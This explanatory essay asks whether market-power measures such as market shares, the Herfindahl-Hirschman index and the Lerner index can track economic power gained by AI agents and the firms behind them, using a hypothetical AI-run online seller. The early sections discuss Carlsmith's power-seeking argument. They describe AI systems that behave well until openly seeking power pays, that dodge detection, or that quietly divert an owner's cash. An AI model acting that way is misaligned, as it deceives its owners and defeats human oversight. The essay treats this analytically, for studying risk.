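# Measuring the economic power of AI agents with market-power metrics

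## What economic power means, and what a measure of it must do

Market power is a firm's ability to keep its price above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Economists measure it with market shares, indices of market concentration, and estimates of how far prices exceed costs. Competition authorities use the same measures when deciding whether to challenge a merger. These tools were developed when people ran firms. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out actions such as pricing or buying with little human direction, can take over part of that work. It is an open question whether the tools could measure how much economic power such agents acquire, or how much goes to the companies that build and run them. Answering it requires first defining power and then deciding whose power to measure.

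### Power in general, and a trillion dollars of damage

Writers on AI risk tend to use the word "power" very broadly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), defines it roughly as whatever helps a wide range of agents pursue a wide range of objectives in a given environment. His examples include money, material goods, computing capacity, infrastructure, energy, skilled labour and social influence. Economic power is the part of this power that an agent gains or uses by owning, trading, hiring and investing.

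Carlsmith needed the definition for a six-step argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. In the fourth step, some deployed AI systems seek power in ways their designers did not intend, and with high impact, which he defined as more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars) from all such systems together. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also cited estimates of about $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He gave the fourth step a 65% chance of coming true if the first three did, but cautioned readers against relying heavily on any of his numbers.

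Carlsmith offered the trillion-dollar figure as an illustration. It would be a poor measure of economic power because it counts damage. An AI system that gained control of a trillion dollars' worth of assets through trading, without harming anyone, would score zero. A runaway program that destroyed a trillion dollars' worth of business records would pass the threshold, even though it might leave nobody more powerful than before. The figure also combines the damage from all the systems, so it could not show which systems caused it or whose they were.

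### Why profit-seeking is hard to classify

Suppose ten online sellers of household goods each have 10% of the market, and one of them has handed its business to an AI agent. The agent sets the price of every product, orders the stock, and invests the spare cash. The owner has told it to make money, and it does. Does making money in this way count as seeking power?

By Carlsmith's definition it is, because few things are useful for as many goals as money. His list of ways a badly behaved AI system might get money includes investing and selling goods and services as well as stealing. He adds that such a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, supplying things that people want to buy. But the other nine sellers also seek profit, and a market economy depends on their doing so. A seller that earns more because it found a cheaper warehouse has done nothing wrong, and its customers may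 get lower prices as a result.

Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when the designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading system that tries to make money and picks the wrong stock has failed, but it is not misaligned. The seller's agent would be misaligned if it moved cash into an account its owner knew nothing about, but not if it earned profits in the ways she had in mind. Much ordinary business falls between those two cases. Suppose the agent signs an exclusive contract with the maker of the most popular kettle, so that the nine rivals cannot stock it. The owner asked for profit, but it is hard to say whether she intended this way of getting it. Carlsmith faces a similar difficulty when designers foresee an unwanted grab for power and deploy the system anyway. He classes such cases as unintended, and admits that the choice is not particularly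 principled.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to a different step, the inference that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them, even to the point of catastrophe. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that money would serve many of his goals. He is happy to collect a salary, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The claim that something would help with many goals is therefore weaker than the claim that many agents will pursue it, and weaker still than the claim that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow about which goals nearly every agent would share. If one assumes little about who designed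 an agent, the list shrinks to keeping its options open, keeping its current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. A cash reserve plausibly helps an agent keep its options open, but it is harder to derive endless expansion from any of these goals.

Carlsmith responds that restraint can reflect a lack of opportunity as well as good character. Most people never try to build a billion-dollar company, because the odds are bad, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The imaginary seller's agent has little room to do harm while the seller has nine equal rivals, so the agent's good conduct at 10% of the market is weak evidence of how it would behave at 60%.

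Measuring an agent's economic power doesn't require settling most of this dispute. The agent's profits can buy the same things whatever its intentions, so a measure should count them the same way. Intention does matter a great deal when someone has to decide whether to stop the agent.

### Wealth, market power and power over people

Economic power is different from wealth, which is what someone owns minus what they owe. It is also different from power over people, for which political science has a standard definition. Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. For example, a policeman who waves traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they would keep right anyway.

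Dahl turned the idea into arithmetic. Take the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, subtract the probability of the same response when A does nothing, and call the difference *M*:

*M* = P(B responds, given that A acts) − P(B responds, given that A does not act)

In his example, a student named Jones has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor politely suggests it, the chance stays at 1%, so *M* is zero. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99% and *M* is 0.98. Dahl also separates the base of power, the resources that someone could draw on, from the use they make of it. He calls the base inert until somebody exploits it.

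A retired investor with $50 million in government bonds has a large power base but exercises little power. She takes whatever interest the market pays, and as long as she leaves the money alone, nobody behaves differently because of her. The owner of the only ferry to a small island may owe the bank more than the boat is worth and still charge twice what the crossing would cost if he had a competitor. Dahl's policeman and professor have power over people without having a fortune or anything to sell.

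The ferry owner does have power over his passengers under a strict reading of Dahl's definition, because they pay a fare that they would not otherwise pay. But the scope of this power (Dahl's term for the range of responses that someone can bring about) is very small. He can affect what they pay to cross and perhaps how often they cross, but not how they vote. Market power is probably best seen as power over people that is limited to the terms of a trade. It can also turn into the other kinds of power, since high fares eventually pay off the boat, and a rich owner can finance a candidate for mayor.

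Dahl's definition of power covers more than open coercion, although some readers have taken it to be only about that. *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015) explains that his concept requires no compulsion, does not assume that one side's gain is the other's loss, is not limited to material resources, and includes influence that works indirectly and over a long time. An AI agent that slowly changed what shoppers want, without threats or price changes, would have power over them in this sense.

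Dahl's definition has another advantage when one of the parties may be software, because his measure, *M*, does not depend on the actor's intent. Who Rules America's *Studying Power* compares Dahl's definition with the older one of the sociologist Max Weber, who understood power as the chance to realise one's own will even against the resistance of others. Applying Weber's definition to an AI agent raises the disputed question of whether a machine can have a will. With *M*, an observer can measure how much the agent changes what people do without answering that question. This stretches Dahl's definition, which he limited to relations among people and human groups on the ground that these would give researchers enough to do, but the subtraction works just as well with a pricing agent in the place of A.

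### Developer, deployer and system

Three parties could hold what people loosely call "AI power": the company that builds the model (the developer), the company that puts it to work (the deployer, in this case the seller of household goods), and the AI system itself.

Suppose the seller rents its agent from a separate developer. The developer collects a fee, can alter or withdraw the model, and may rent the same model to the other nine sellers. The seller owns the stock, the brand, the bank account and any profit. The agent cannot legally own assets or claim the profits it earns, so any power it has can only be control over decisions. Here, a firm's "controller" means whoever or whatever actually makes its decisions, regardless of who owns the firm.

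A company's owner can lose control of it without any change in the share register. Carlsmith counts corporations as human agents because they consist largely of people, though he says this need not make them harmless. He also says that human abilities and values constrain them in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human corporation. The imaginary seller could change from a corporation made up largely of people to a fully non-human one over a few years, while keeping its owner, its name and its 10% of the market.

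Dahl saw the same difficulty in ordinary firms. In his example, the head of the sales department at the XYZ Corporation proposes every policy to the president, who then announces it. The top officials comply at once, so the president appears to be in charge. Dahl uses the case to show that an investigator has to know who acted first. An AI agent would be in the sales manager's position, and the firm's owner in the president's, if the agent drew up the price list that the owner signed each week.

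### Four tests

Dahl ends his article with a dialogue between a theorist and a sceptic. The sceptic complains that researchers almost never have the data that the definition of power calls for, and would rather drop the concept. The theorist replies that a clear concept is worth keeping even so, because it shows in what way each practical measure is defective. Four tests can do the same work for measures of the economic power of AI agents and of the firms behind them. A good measure

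1. rises when power rises,
2. does not rise otherwise,
3. identifies the right holder, and
4. gives warning in time.

A measure fails the first test if it misses power that someone has gained. If the seller's agent invested its profits in a parcel company that all ten sellers depend on, the seller's share of household goods would still be 10%, and anyone who watched only that share would miss the added power.

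The second test is whether a measure gives false alarms. If a fire closes a rival's warehouse for a month, the seller's share may jump to 15% and fall back again, with no lasting gain in power. Dahl found a subtler kind of false alarm when he and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on foreign policy and on tax policy between 1946 and 1954. The definition required a record of what each senator did before a vote, but no such record existed, so the researchers used the votes themselves. Dahl saw that a senator with no influence could then rank first by guessing each time how the majority would vote and voting with it, which he called the problem of the chameleon.

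An AI agent could easily be a chameleon. If an owner has approved every price list for two years, she may have stopped reading them and left the agent to run the firm. Or the agent may have learned her preferences so well that it proposes only what she would have chosen herself, in which case she is still in control. The log of approvals is identical in both cases, so a measure built on it would fail both the second and third tests. Telling the cases apart would require testing how she responds to a proposal she ought to dislike, for instance by occasionally adding an absurd price to the list and checking whether she removes it.

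Carlsmith's threshold of a trillion dollars in damage fails the fourth test because the damage has to happen before anyone can count it. He also gives reasons to expect less warning as AI systems improve. More capable systems can better predict which attempts to gain power would be caught, and a system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment, until openly seeking power became worth the risk.

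Measuring resources can give early warning of economic power, because resources are visible before anyone uses them. Dahl warns, however, that resources indicate power only if one can infer from them how other people will respond. The responses themselves are better evidence, but they come later. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which describes how a market is divided among its sellers, is closer to a measure of resources, while the Lerner index, which compares price with cost, is closer to a measure of responses.

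Even a measure that did well on all four tests might not allow every comparison. Dahl compares his own power with that of the New Haven police. He can almost always get ten reluctant students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the police can keep about half the students who park near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thinks we can't say who has more power, because there is no valid way to put the number of people, the kind of response and the change in probability on one scale. Adding an agent's power over kettle prices to its power over a supplier would raise the same problem.

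In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to propose several formal definitions of an agent's power. He proves a related limit, that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing something about its final goals. Without that knowledge, it may be impossible to say whether a second warehouse or a larger advertising budget would give the seller's agent more power. Tarsney also finds that the idea of power-seeking is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If the same holds for measurement, comparisons of power would be clearest when a warning is much less useful.

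## Drawing the market and calculating concentration

The imaginary seller run by an AI agent has 10% of online sales of household goods. It might also sell a third of the electric kettles that people in one country buy online, and account for far less than 1% of all retail sales. All three shares can be correct, but they suggest very different amounts of power. Before measuring a market's concentration, an analyst must decide which products and places belong to it, and then what to count.

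### Where the market ends

Economists define the relevant market as the set of products and places among which buyers can readily switch. They usually draw its boundary with the hypothetical monopolist test, which the US Department of Justice introduced in its 1982 merger guidelines. They start with a narrow group of products and consider whether a single firm that controlled all of them would profit from a small but lasting price increase, usually 5% and sometimes 10%. If it would, the group is a market, because too few buyers would switch to other products. If so many buyers would switch that the increase would be unprofitable, economists add the products those buyers would choose instead and repeat the test on the wider group.

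Suppose the ten online sellers charge $100 for a typical basket of goods that costs them $60 to supply. One owner of all ten who raised the price to $105 would earn $45 on each basket instead of $40, and so could lose up to 11% of sales before the rise stopped paying. In general,

break-even loss of sales = *X* / (*X* + *M*)

where *X* is the price rise and *M* the margin over marginal cost, both as percentages of the original price. Here that is 5 / (5 + 40), or 11%. If only 6% of sales would go to ordinary shops, online household goods are a market of their own, and the seller has 10% of it. If 15% would go, the shops belong in the market as well. Should they sell three times as much as the ten websites together, the seller's share falls to 2.5%, although nothing about the seller has changed.

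The market in which the seller rents its agent is harder to draw. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the prices of 318 language models, collected in March 2026. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, and input prices ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens. A seller whose agent negotiates with suppliers is unlikely to switch to the cheapest model if the price of its current one rises by 5%. The cheapest and most expensive models are therefore probably in different markets, and a single concentration figure for "AI models" mixes them. The basic versions of most AI assistants are free to consumers, so for those the test needs a small drop in quality instead of a price rise.

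### Testing at a price that is already too high

The hypothetical monopolist test has a well-known problem, illustrated by a 1956 US Supreme Court case over whether the chemical company DuPont had monopolised cellophane. DuPont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, but less than 20% of all flexible wrapping, which included waxed paper and foil. The court found that buyers would readily switch among these materials, so it defined the market as flexible wrapping and ruled for DuPont.

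A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive too many customers away. At that price customers are on the verge of switching, so almost any monopolist appears to have plenty of competitors. The cellophane fallacy is the mistake of concluding from this that the monopolist lacks market power.

The same error could arise with the imaginary sellers. Suppose the competitive price for the basket would be $80, but the ten sellers already hold it at $100. A 5% increase from $100 might send a fifth of the buyers to ordinary shops, while the same increase from $80 would drive away hardly anyone. An investigator who started from $100 would conclude that the shops belong in the market and that the seller has 2.5% of it. The test therefore understates the seller's share when the sellers have already been exercising market power.

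This matters less for a merger, where the authority usually wants to know whether prices will get worse than they are today. Measuring a firm's existing power requires the competitive price as a starting point, and nobody can observe that price directly. An investigator can estimate it from costs, but the market share then depends on a comparison of price with cost, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

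### From shares to a single number

Once the market is defined, the investigator has to choose a unit for measuring market share. For household goods, revenue is the natural choice, though the number of parcels or customers would also work. The choice of unit can change the ranking. In a market for AI models with two developers, for example, one might sell 90% of the tokens at $0.10 per million and the other 10% at $10 per million. The second developer would then have 10% of the market by tokens but 92% by revenue.

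The simplest summary adds up the largest shares. Three of the ten equal sellers have 30% between them. This top-three share is easy to understand, but it is the same whether the three are equal or one of them dwarfs the other two. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes account of the difference by squaring each share before adding:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

where each *s* is one firm's share in percent. Ten equal sellers give 10 × 10², or 1,000. A monopoly gives 100², or 10,000, and a market of countless tiny firms comes close to zero. Dividing the HHI by 10,000 gives the chance that two dollars of spending picked at random went to the same seller, which is 10% here. Turning the fraction over, 10,000 / HHI is the number of equal firms that would produce the same index. A market at 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms, however many firms it really has.

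The index began as a measure of power between countries. Albert Hirschman was studying how a large state could make smaller trading partners dependent on it and exploit that dependence, and in 1945 he published an index of how heavily a country's trade was concentrated on a few partners. Orris Herfindahl arrived at the sum of squared shares in a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Hirschman pointed out in 1964 that he had been first, according to Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

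Squaring makes the index depend mostly on the leader. Suppose the seller's agent does well and the nine rivals shrink equally to make room:

| The seller's share | Each rival's share | Top-three share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 8.9% | 38% | 1,111 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 46% | 1,444 |
| 40% | 6.7% | 53% | 2,000 |
| 60% | 4.4% | 69% | 3,778 |

The index barely moves while the seller doubles its share, and then climbs steeply.

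### The official thresholds

The US agencies that review mergers, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have changed the HHI level above which they consider a market highly concentrated. The threshold was 1,800 in 1982. In 2010 they raised it to 2,500 and classified markets from 1,500 to 2,500 as moderately concentrated. The 2023 Merger Guidelines returned the threshold to 1,800. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger will harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can try to rebut this presumption.

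The 2023 guidelines stayed in effect after the administration that wrote them left office. Andrew Ferguson, then chairman of the FTC, confirmed this to his staff in February 2025, and Akimitsu's study, dated August 2026, still treats 1,800 as the agencies' current threshold.

If two of the ten equal sellers merged, the HHI would rise from 1,000 to 1,200 and the merged firm would have 20% of the market, so neither presumption would apply. If one seller instead grew by winning customers equally from the other nine, it would need about 37% of the market before the HHI passed 1,800.

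### Five counts of the AI market

Published figures for AI models and agents in 2026 fall on both sides of the official line, mainly because researchers count different things.

Counting consumers gives the highest concentration. In July 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world's AI-agent sector. Its English summary, *AI agents*, gives no source for the figure, but the full opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*, traces it through a French news site to Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. The 84% is therefore a commercial estimate, and it covers the whole world, although the opinion concerns competition in France.

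Three firms that together hold 84% of the market add least to the HHI when each holds 28%, so the index must be at least 84² / 3, or 2,352. It is higher because their shares are unequal. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) gives the Sensor Tower shares for the end of May: 46.4% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, 27.7% for Google's Gemini, 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, and less than 5% for every other assistant. The squares of the three leading shares add up to 3,026. The other assistants can add at most about 75, which would require three of them to have just under 5% each. The HHI is therefore between roughly 3,030 and 3,100, which is as concentrated as a market with a little over three equal firms.

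These are shares of monthly active users, according to 199IT's *Sensor Tower：2026年5月底ChatGPT月活份额降至46.4%首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data. Sensor Tower credits ChatGPT with over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini with 662 million and Claude with about 245 million. Dividing each number by the matching share gives about 2.4 billion, which looks like the sum of all the assistants' users. If so, someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. Such double counting is probably common, since the French authority found that people often use several agents side by side. Someone who asks for one recipe a month also counts as much as someone who works with an assistant all day.

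The imaginary seller would hardly show up in such a count. It reaches its agent through an API, a connection that lets one company's software use another's, and the agent may process more text in an hour than a household does in a year. OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through one API, has a count that better fits the seller. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of 1,149 from OpenRouter's provider shares for 20 July 2026. The largest provider had 19% and no other reached 16%. The figure is a lower bound, because he kept the smallest providers in the total but left out their squared shares.

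OpenRouter is a single platform, and Akimitsu warns that it is not a census of model use. Companies that sign up to a service for switching between models probably switch more than most, while those that buy everything directly from a single developer may not appear in OpenRouter's data. The platform's low concentration may therefore be partly due to who uses it.

The same data look very different by country. Chinese developers' models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American ones about 33%. If each country were one supplier, these two shares would give an HHI of about 5,400. The company figure is the better guide as long as Chinese developers compete with one another, but the country figure would be better if their government could tell them all whom to serve.

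Du puts the HHI of the market for running language models at 2,086 in the first quarter of 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. The fall in OpenAI's share from 65% to 34% explains the whole drop, since the square of that share fell from more than 4,200 points to about 1,150. Du uses the 2010 threshold of 2,500 to call the 2026 market moderately concentrated, and sees less urgency for antitrust action. Under the 2023 guidelines, which were already in force when the paper appeared, 2,086 is highly concentrated. The shares are also less certain than a four-digit HHI suggests, because Du had no data on transaction volumes and estimated the shares from a proxy that the paper does not identify.

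Akimitsu also reports an index of about 490 for 2025, based on how many frontier models each organisation had released. This index measures research and engineering activity, but it is a poor measure of market power because a model that hardly anyone uses adds as much to its developer's share as one with a billion users.

The lowest figure comes from counting business relationships. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or works with whom from news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards. A company's share is its fraction of all the relationships, and repeated reports of the same kind of tie between two companies in one month count once. For relationships that concern AI models, the HHI is 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1 (360 on the 10,000-point scale), the same as in a market of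 about 28 companies with equal shares.

This index counts a billion-dollar supply contract the same as a small pilot project. Its 1,204 companies include customers and partners as well as developers, which lowers the figure. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. Despite the figure of 360, they call the network highly concentrated, partly because the best-connected tenth of the companies hold about 85% of the ties in this part of it.

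Cen and colleagues' data over time show that two measures of concentration can move in opposite directions. For the network as a whole, the share of the top tenth has trended upwards since late 2023, and so has the number of equal companies implied by the HHI. Cen and colleagues take both as signs of rising concentration, but a larger number of equal companies means a lower HHI. Both trends can be real if many small companies are joining the network while the largest tenth gains ties even faster. The HHI would then be falling because of the new small companies, which should do little to reassure an observer worried about a few dominant ones.

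| What each study counts | Period | HHI | Equal firms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of AI assistants | May 2026 | about 3,030–3,100 | 3.3 | calculated from shares in The Indian Express |
| Unidentified proxy for sales of model use | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 | Du |
| Use of models through OpenRouter | July 2026 | at least 1,149 | at most 8.7 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 | Akimitsu |
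| Documented business relationships | 2022–2026 | 360 | 28 | Cen and colleagues |

Revenue shares would be more useful than any of these for judging economic power, because revenue pays for everything else a company might do, but no usable set of them exists. Sensor Tower estimates that consumers would spend over $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, but that excludes business spending. A proper calculation would need every large developer's revenue from model use, separated from its other income, and would have to count revenue only once when one company resells another's model. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes market-share data as difficult to obtain.

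Download counts would help account for use that OpenRouter's figures and developers' sales both miss, because a business can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy, on its own computers. But one download can serve a million customers or none, and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly. Developers also have little power over users who have their own copy. If the seller's agent ran on a downloaded model, the developer could not raise the price or cut off access. A developer with half of all downloads might therefore have less power over its users than one with a tenth of the market for rented models.

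### Does concentration show power?

Even an accurate HHI measures only how buyers have divided their purchases among sellers, and economists have long disagreed about whether that division is evidence of market power. Mid-century researchers often found that firms in concentrated industries earned higher profits, and many concluded that concentration let firms raise prices. In 1973, Harold Demsetz, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered another explanation. He argued that some firms are better than their rivals, so they earn higher profits and also grow larger, which makes the industry concentrated.

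Demsetz also proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart. If concentration raises prices, small firms in the industry should benefit too, since they sell at the same high prices. If the large firms are just more efficient, only they should earn more. In his data, small firms in concentrated industries did no better than small firms elsewhere, which supports the efficiency explanation.

Suppose the seller's agent reorganises the warehouse and cuts the cost of a basket from $60 to $50. It then lowers the price from $100 to $95, and the seller gains customers until it has 40% of the market. The HHI doubles to 2,000, which the agencies call highly concentrated, even though customers pay less than before. This is a false alarm if the index is supposed to detect prices above the competitive level.

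It is less clearly a false alarm about economic power in the broader sense. The seller now earns $45 on a basket instead of $40 and, if the market has not grown, sells four times as many, so its profit is four and a half times what it was. That money can buy the same warehouses, companies and influence as money from overcharging. Efficiency also doesn't prevent the seller from raising its price later, once some rivals have closed and others would need a year to expand. Demsetz's objection is therefore much stronger against treating a large share as evidence of wrongdoing than against treating it as evidence of power.

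Concentration can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the ten sellers' agents all learned not to undercut one another, prices would rise while the HHI stayed at 1,000. A price war that drove four of the sellers out of business would lower prices, at least for a while, and raise the HHI to about 1,700. In 2019, the economists Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton warned against going back to inferring market power directly from concentration. In Akimitsu's summary, they argue that finding out what is going on takes detailed study of each industry. Carl Shapiro argued the same year that what matters is why concentration rose.

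Akimitsu also cites two findings that show how much measured concentration depends on where the market's boundaries are drawn. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues found in 2021 that concentration in American product markets rose nationally between 1990 and 2014 but fell locally. Both can happen when a chain opens a shop in a town with a single local store, because the town goes from one seller to two while the chain's national share grows. C. Lanier Benkard and colleagues reported in 2026 that the median HHI fell between 1994 and 2019 in narrow markets of the kind a merger review would use.

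Akimitsu argues that his figures avoid this difficulty because each layer of the supply chain is a single step for which users have no substitute. That may be true of some specialised equipment, but it is hard to accept for models, because "use a model" covers everything from sorting customer reviews to writing software. The French authority describes Anthropic as known mainly for its coding agent, so Claude's 10.3% share of assistant users probably understates Anthropic's position among programmers and may overstate its position among shoppers. If AI companies keep moving into one another's specialities, each narrow market could become less concentrated while a few companies grow larger overall.

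### How long leaders stay in front

A firm with a large market share has little power over prices if customers would leave and rivals would expand as soon as it abused its position. Economists call a market contestable when the threat of entry keeps even the leading firm in check. The OECD's brief has some of the best evidence that the market for AI models is contestable. It tracks what the OECD calls the AI economic frontier, the best performance available at each price. Models stay on that frontier for only a few months before something better or cheaper replaces them. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight. From January 2024 to April 2026, the number of developers offering language models for reasoning, coding and similar work rose from 9 to 47, and the OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%.

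Market shares can also change quickly. By Du's estimates, the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. An estimate of OpenAI's power based on its 65% share in early 2023 would have needed sharp revision within three years.

But the frontier is a ranking of models, and market power belongs to the companies behind them. If three companies took turns at the top, they might lead for a decade even if no model stayed there for more than a few months. The growth from two developers to eight is better evidence of competition, since it shows that newcomers can reach the frontier. Even so, the OECD calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large firms dominate it, and expects the risks to competition to grow as companies with their own chips, data and cloud services use those advantages.

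A company can also reach the frontier and still struggle to win customers. The French authority concluded that barriers to entry are lower for AI agents than for training models, since a new company can build on someone else's model, but that barriers to expansion are higher than barriers to entry. Microsoft can put its assistant into Office and Google can put Gemini into Android phones, while a newcomer has to find users one by one. An agent that has stored months of a person's preferences is hard to leave, because those records do not move easily to a competitor. ChatGPT's share of users fell from above 50% in January 2026 to 46.4% at the end of May, changing much more slowly than the set of models on the frontier.

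For the imaginary seller, contestability would depend on details that market shares don't measure. If its agent performs equally well with any of eight developers' models, the seller can threaten to leave, so its current developer has little power over it. If the agent has spent two years learning suppliers' quirks in a form that works with only one model, the threat to switch to one of the other seven developers is much weaker.

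### Power gained without a merger

Defenders of the HHI can answer many of these objections by pointing out that merger authorities use it to decide which deals deserve a closer look, before they examine costs, entry and the reasons for concentration. A screen can be crude if a careful investigation follows. *Concentration Thresholds for Horizontal Mergers* (Nocke and Whinston, 2022) finds support in both theory and data that, when the worry is that the merged firm will raise its own prices, authorities should screen mergers by how much they change the HHI and ignore its level.

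The change has a simple form. If firms with shares *a* and *b* merge, the sum of squares goes up by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

A merger between two of the ten sellers raises the HHI by 2*ab*, which is 2 × 10 × 10, or 200. This increase is informative because the merger removes competition between the two firms, and 2*ab* is larger when customers buy a lot from both.

An AI agent that makes its owner's business grow does not remove a competitor by contract, as a merger does. When the seller goes from 10% to 20% of the market by attracting customers, the HHI rises by 111, but all nine rivals are still trying to win those customers back. The reason for watching the change in the HHI after a merger therefore does not apply to growth. That leaves the level of the HHI, which Nocke and Whinston would have merger authorities ignore.

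The level of the HHI also reacts late. If the seller tripled its share to 30%, the HHI would be 1,444, which still counted as unconcentrated under the 2010 guidelines. Under American monopoly law, which covers power gained by growth, courts look mainly at the individual firm's share and conduct, and they seldom find monopoly power below half of the market. A seller that started at 10% would have to multiply its sales several times over before it crossed either threshold.

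The HHI is also a poor measure of any one agent's power because it describes the market as a whole. If one firm has 28% of the market and nine others have 8% each, the HHI is 1,360, whether the agent's firm is the largest or is one of the nine and the largest is run entirely by people. For power gained by growth, the firm's own share is more informative because it is specific to that firm, provided it is counted in the same way every quarter within the same market. A sustained rise would be a reason to find out whether the firm had become cheaper, had locked up a popular supplier, or had outlasted rivals that could no longer afford to compete.

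## Measuring how far prices exceed costs

In 1934 the economist Abba Lerner proposed measuring monopoly power from a firm's prices and costs instead of its share of sales. The Lerner index compares the price with the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit:

Lerner index = (*P* − *MC*) / *P*

The ten online sellers of household goods charge $100 for a basket that costs them $60 to supply, so each has an index of 0.40. Under perfect competition the price equals marginal cost and the index is zero. It approaches 1 when marginal cost is tiny compared with the price. Many economists instead use the markup, price divided by marginal cost, which is 1.67 for these sellers. The index equals 1 − 1/markup.

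An analyst can calculate the Lerner index without defining the market. Counting ordinary shops as competitors cut the seller's market share from 10% to 2.5%, but its Lerner index is 0.40 either way.

The index doesn't account for size. A village shop that buys torches for $5 and sells them for $10 has an index of 0.50, while a supermarket chain might have 0.05. If the shop sells $100,000 of goods a year and the chain $10 billion, the chain still earns 10,000 times as much above marginal cost. Multiplying the index by revenue therefore gives a better measure of what a firm could do with its money. The index also understates the power of a monopolist that wastes money. If its costs crept up from $60 to $95 because nobody had a reason to control them, and its price stayed at $100, the index would fall to 0.05, though its customers would have no more choice than before.

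### How customers' options set the index

The elasticity of demand, written ε here, is the percentage of sales lost when the price rises by 1%. If all ten sellers raised their prices by 5% and lost 6% of their sales to ordinary shops, the elasticity for the ten together would be about 6/5, or 1.2.

Suppose one owner controls all ten and considers a 1% rise. She gains 1% of *P* on every basket she still sells. She also loses ε% of her sales, and each lost sale costs her *P* − *MC*. At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal:

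*P* = ε × (*P* − *MC*), so (*P* − *MC*) / *P* = 1/ε

A monopolist's Lerner index is therefore one divided by the elasticity it faces. An elasticity of 10, which means customers leave readily, gives an index of 0.10, and an elasticity of 2 gives 0.50. An elasticity of 1.2 gives 0.83, about twice the sellers' actual index of 0.40, so a single owner would keep raising the price beyond $100 until customers became more willing to leave.

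With ten separate owners, the result depends on how they compete. In a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, each firm decides how much to sell, and the market price adjusts until buyers take the total, *Q*. One extra unit lowers the price by *P*/(ε*Q*). A firm that already sells *q* units loses that amount on each of them, so it expands until its extra revenue has fallen to its marginal cost:

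*P* − *q* × *P*/(ε*Q*) = *MC*

Since *q*/*Q* is the firm's market share *s*, rearranging gives

(*P* − *MC*) / *P* = *s*/ε

A firm with a tenth of the market bears only a tenth of the loss when the price falls, and its rivals bear the rest, so it is more willing to sell more than a monopolist would be. The share-weighted average of the index across the market is the sum of *s* × *s*/ε, which equals HHI/ε. Shares here are fractions, so ten equal sellers have an HHI of 0.10 instead of 1,000.

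If the elasticity stayed at 1.2, ten sellers competing in this way would have an index of 0.10/1.2, or 0.083, and would charge about $65. They actually charge $100, which makes their index almost five times as high. The gap may exist because customers are attached to particular sellers, because the sellers have stopped undercutting one another, or because the $60 leaves out some costs, and the HHI is the same in all three cases.

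Suppose that one seller has 40% of the market, nine equal rivals share the rest, and the rivals' costs are still $60. By the same formula, the rivals have an index of 0.056, which puts the price at about $63.50. The leader has an index of 0.33, so its cost per basket is about $42. The leader's index has quadrupled, but customers pay about $2 less per basket. In Cournot's model, when firms sell the same product, a firm is larger than its rivals because its costs are lower, much as Demsetz argued.

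De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, accept the HHI as a good measure of market power where firms compete as in Cournot's model and the market's boundaries are stable. They add that concentration does not necessarily track market power when products differ, which is one reason they estimate markups for each firm.

### Estimating a markup from company accounts

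Almost nobody outside a firm can observe its marginal cost. Economists who study a single industry, such as cars, breakfast cereal or beer, usually estimate how customers respond to prices, assume a model of competition, and work backwards to the cost that would make the observed prices the most profitable ones. This requires data on the price and quantity of each product, which do not exist for thousands of companies over several decades.

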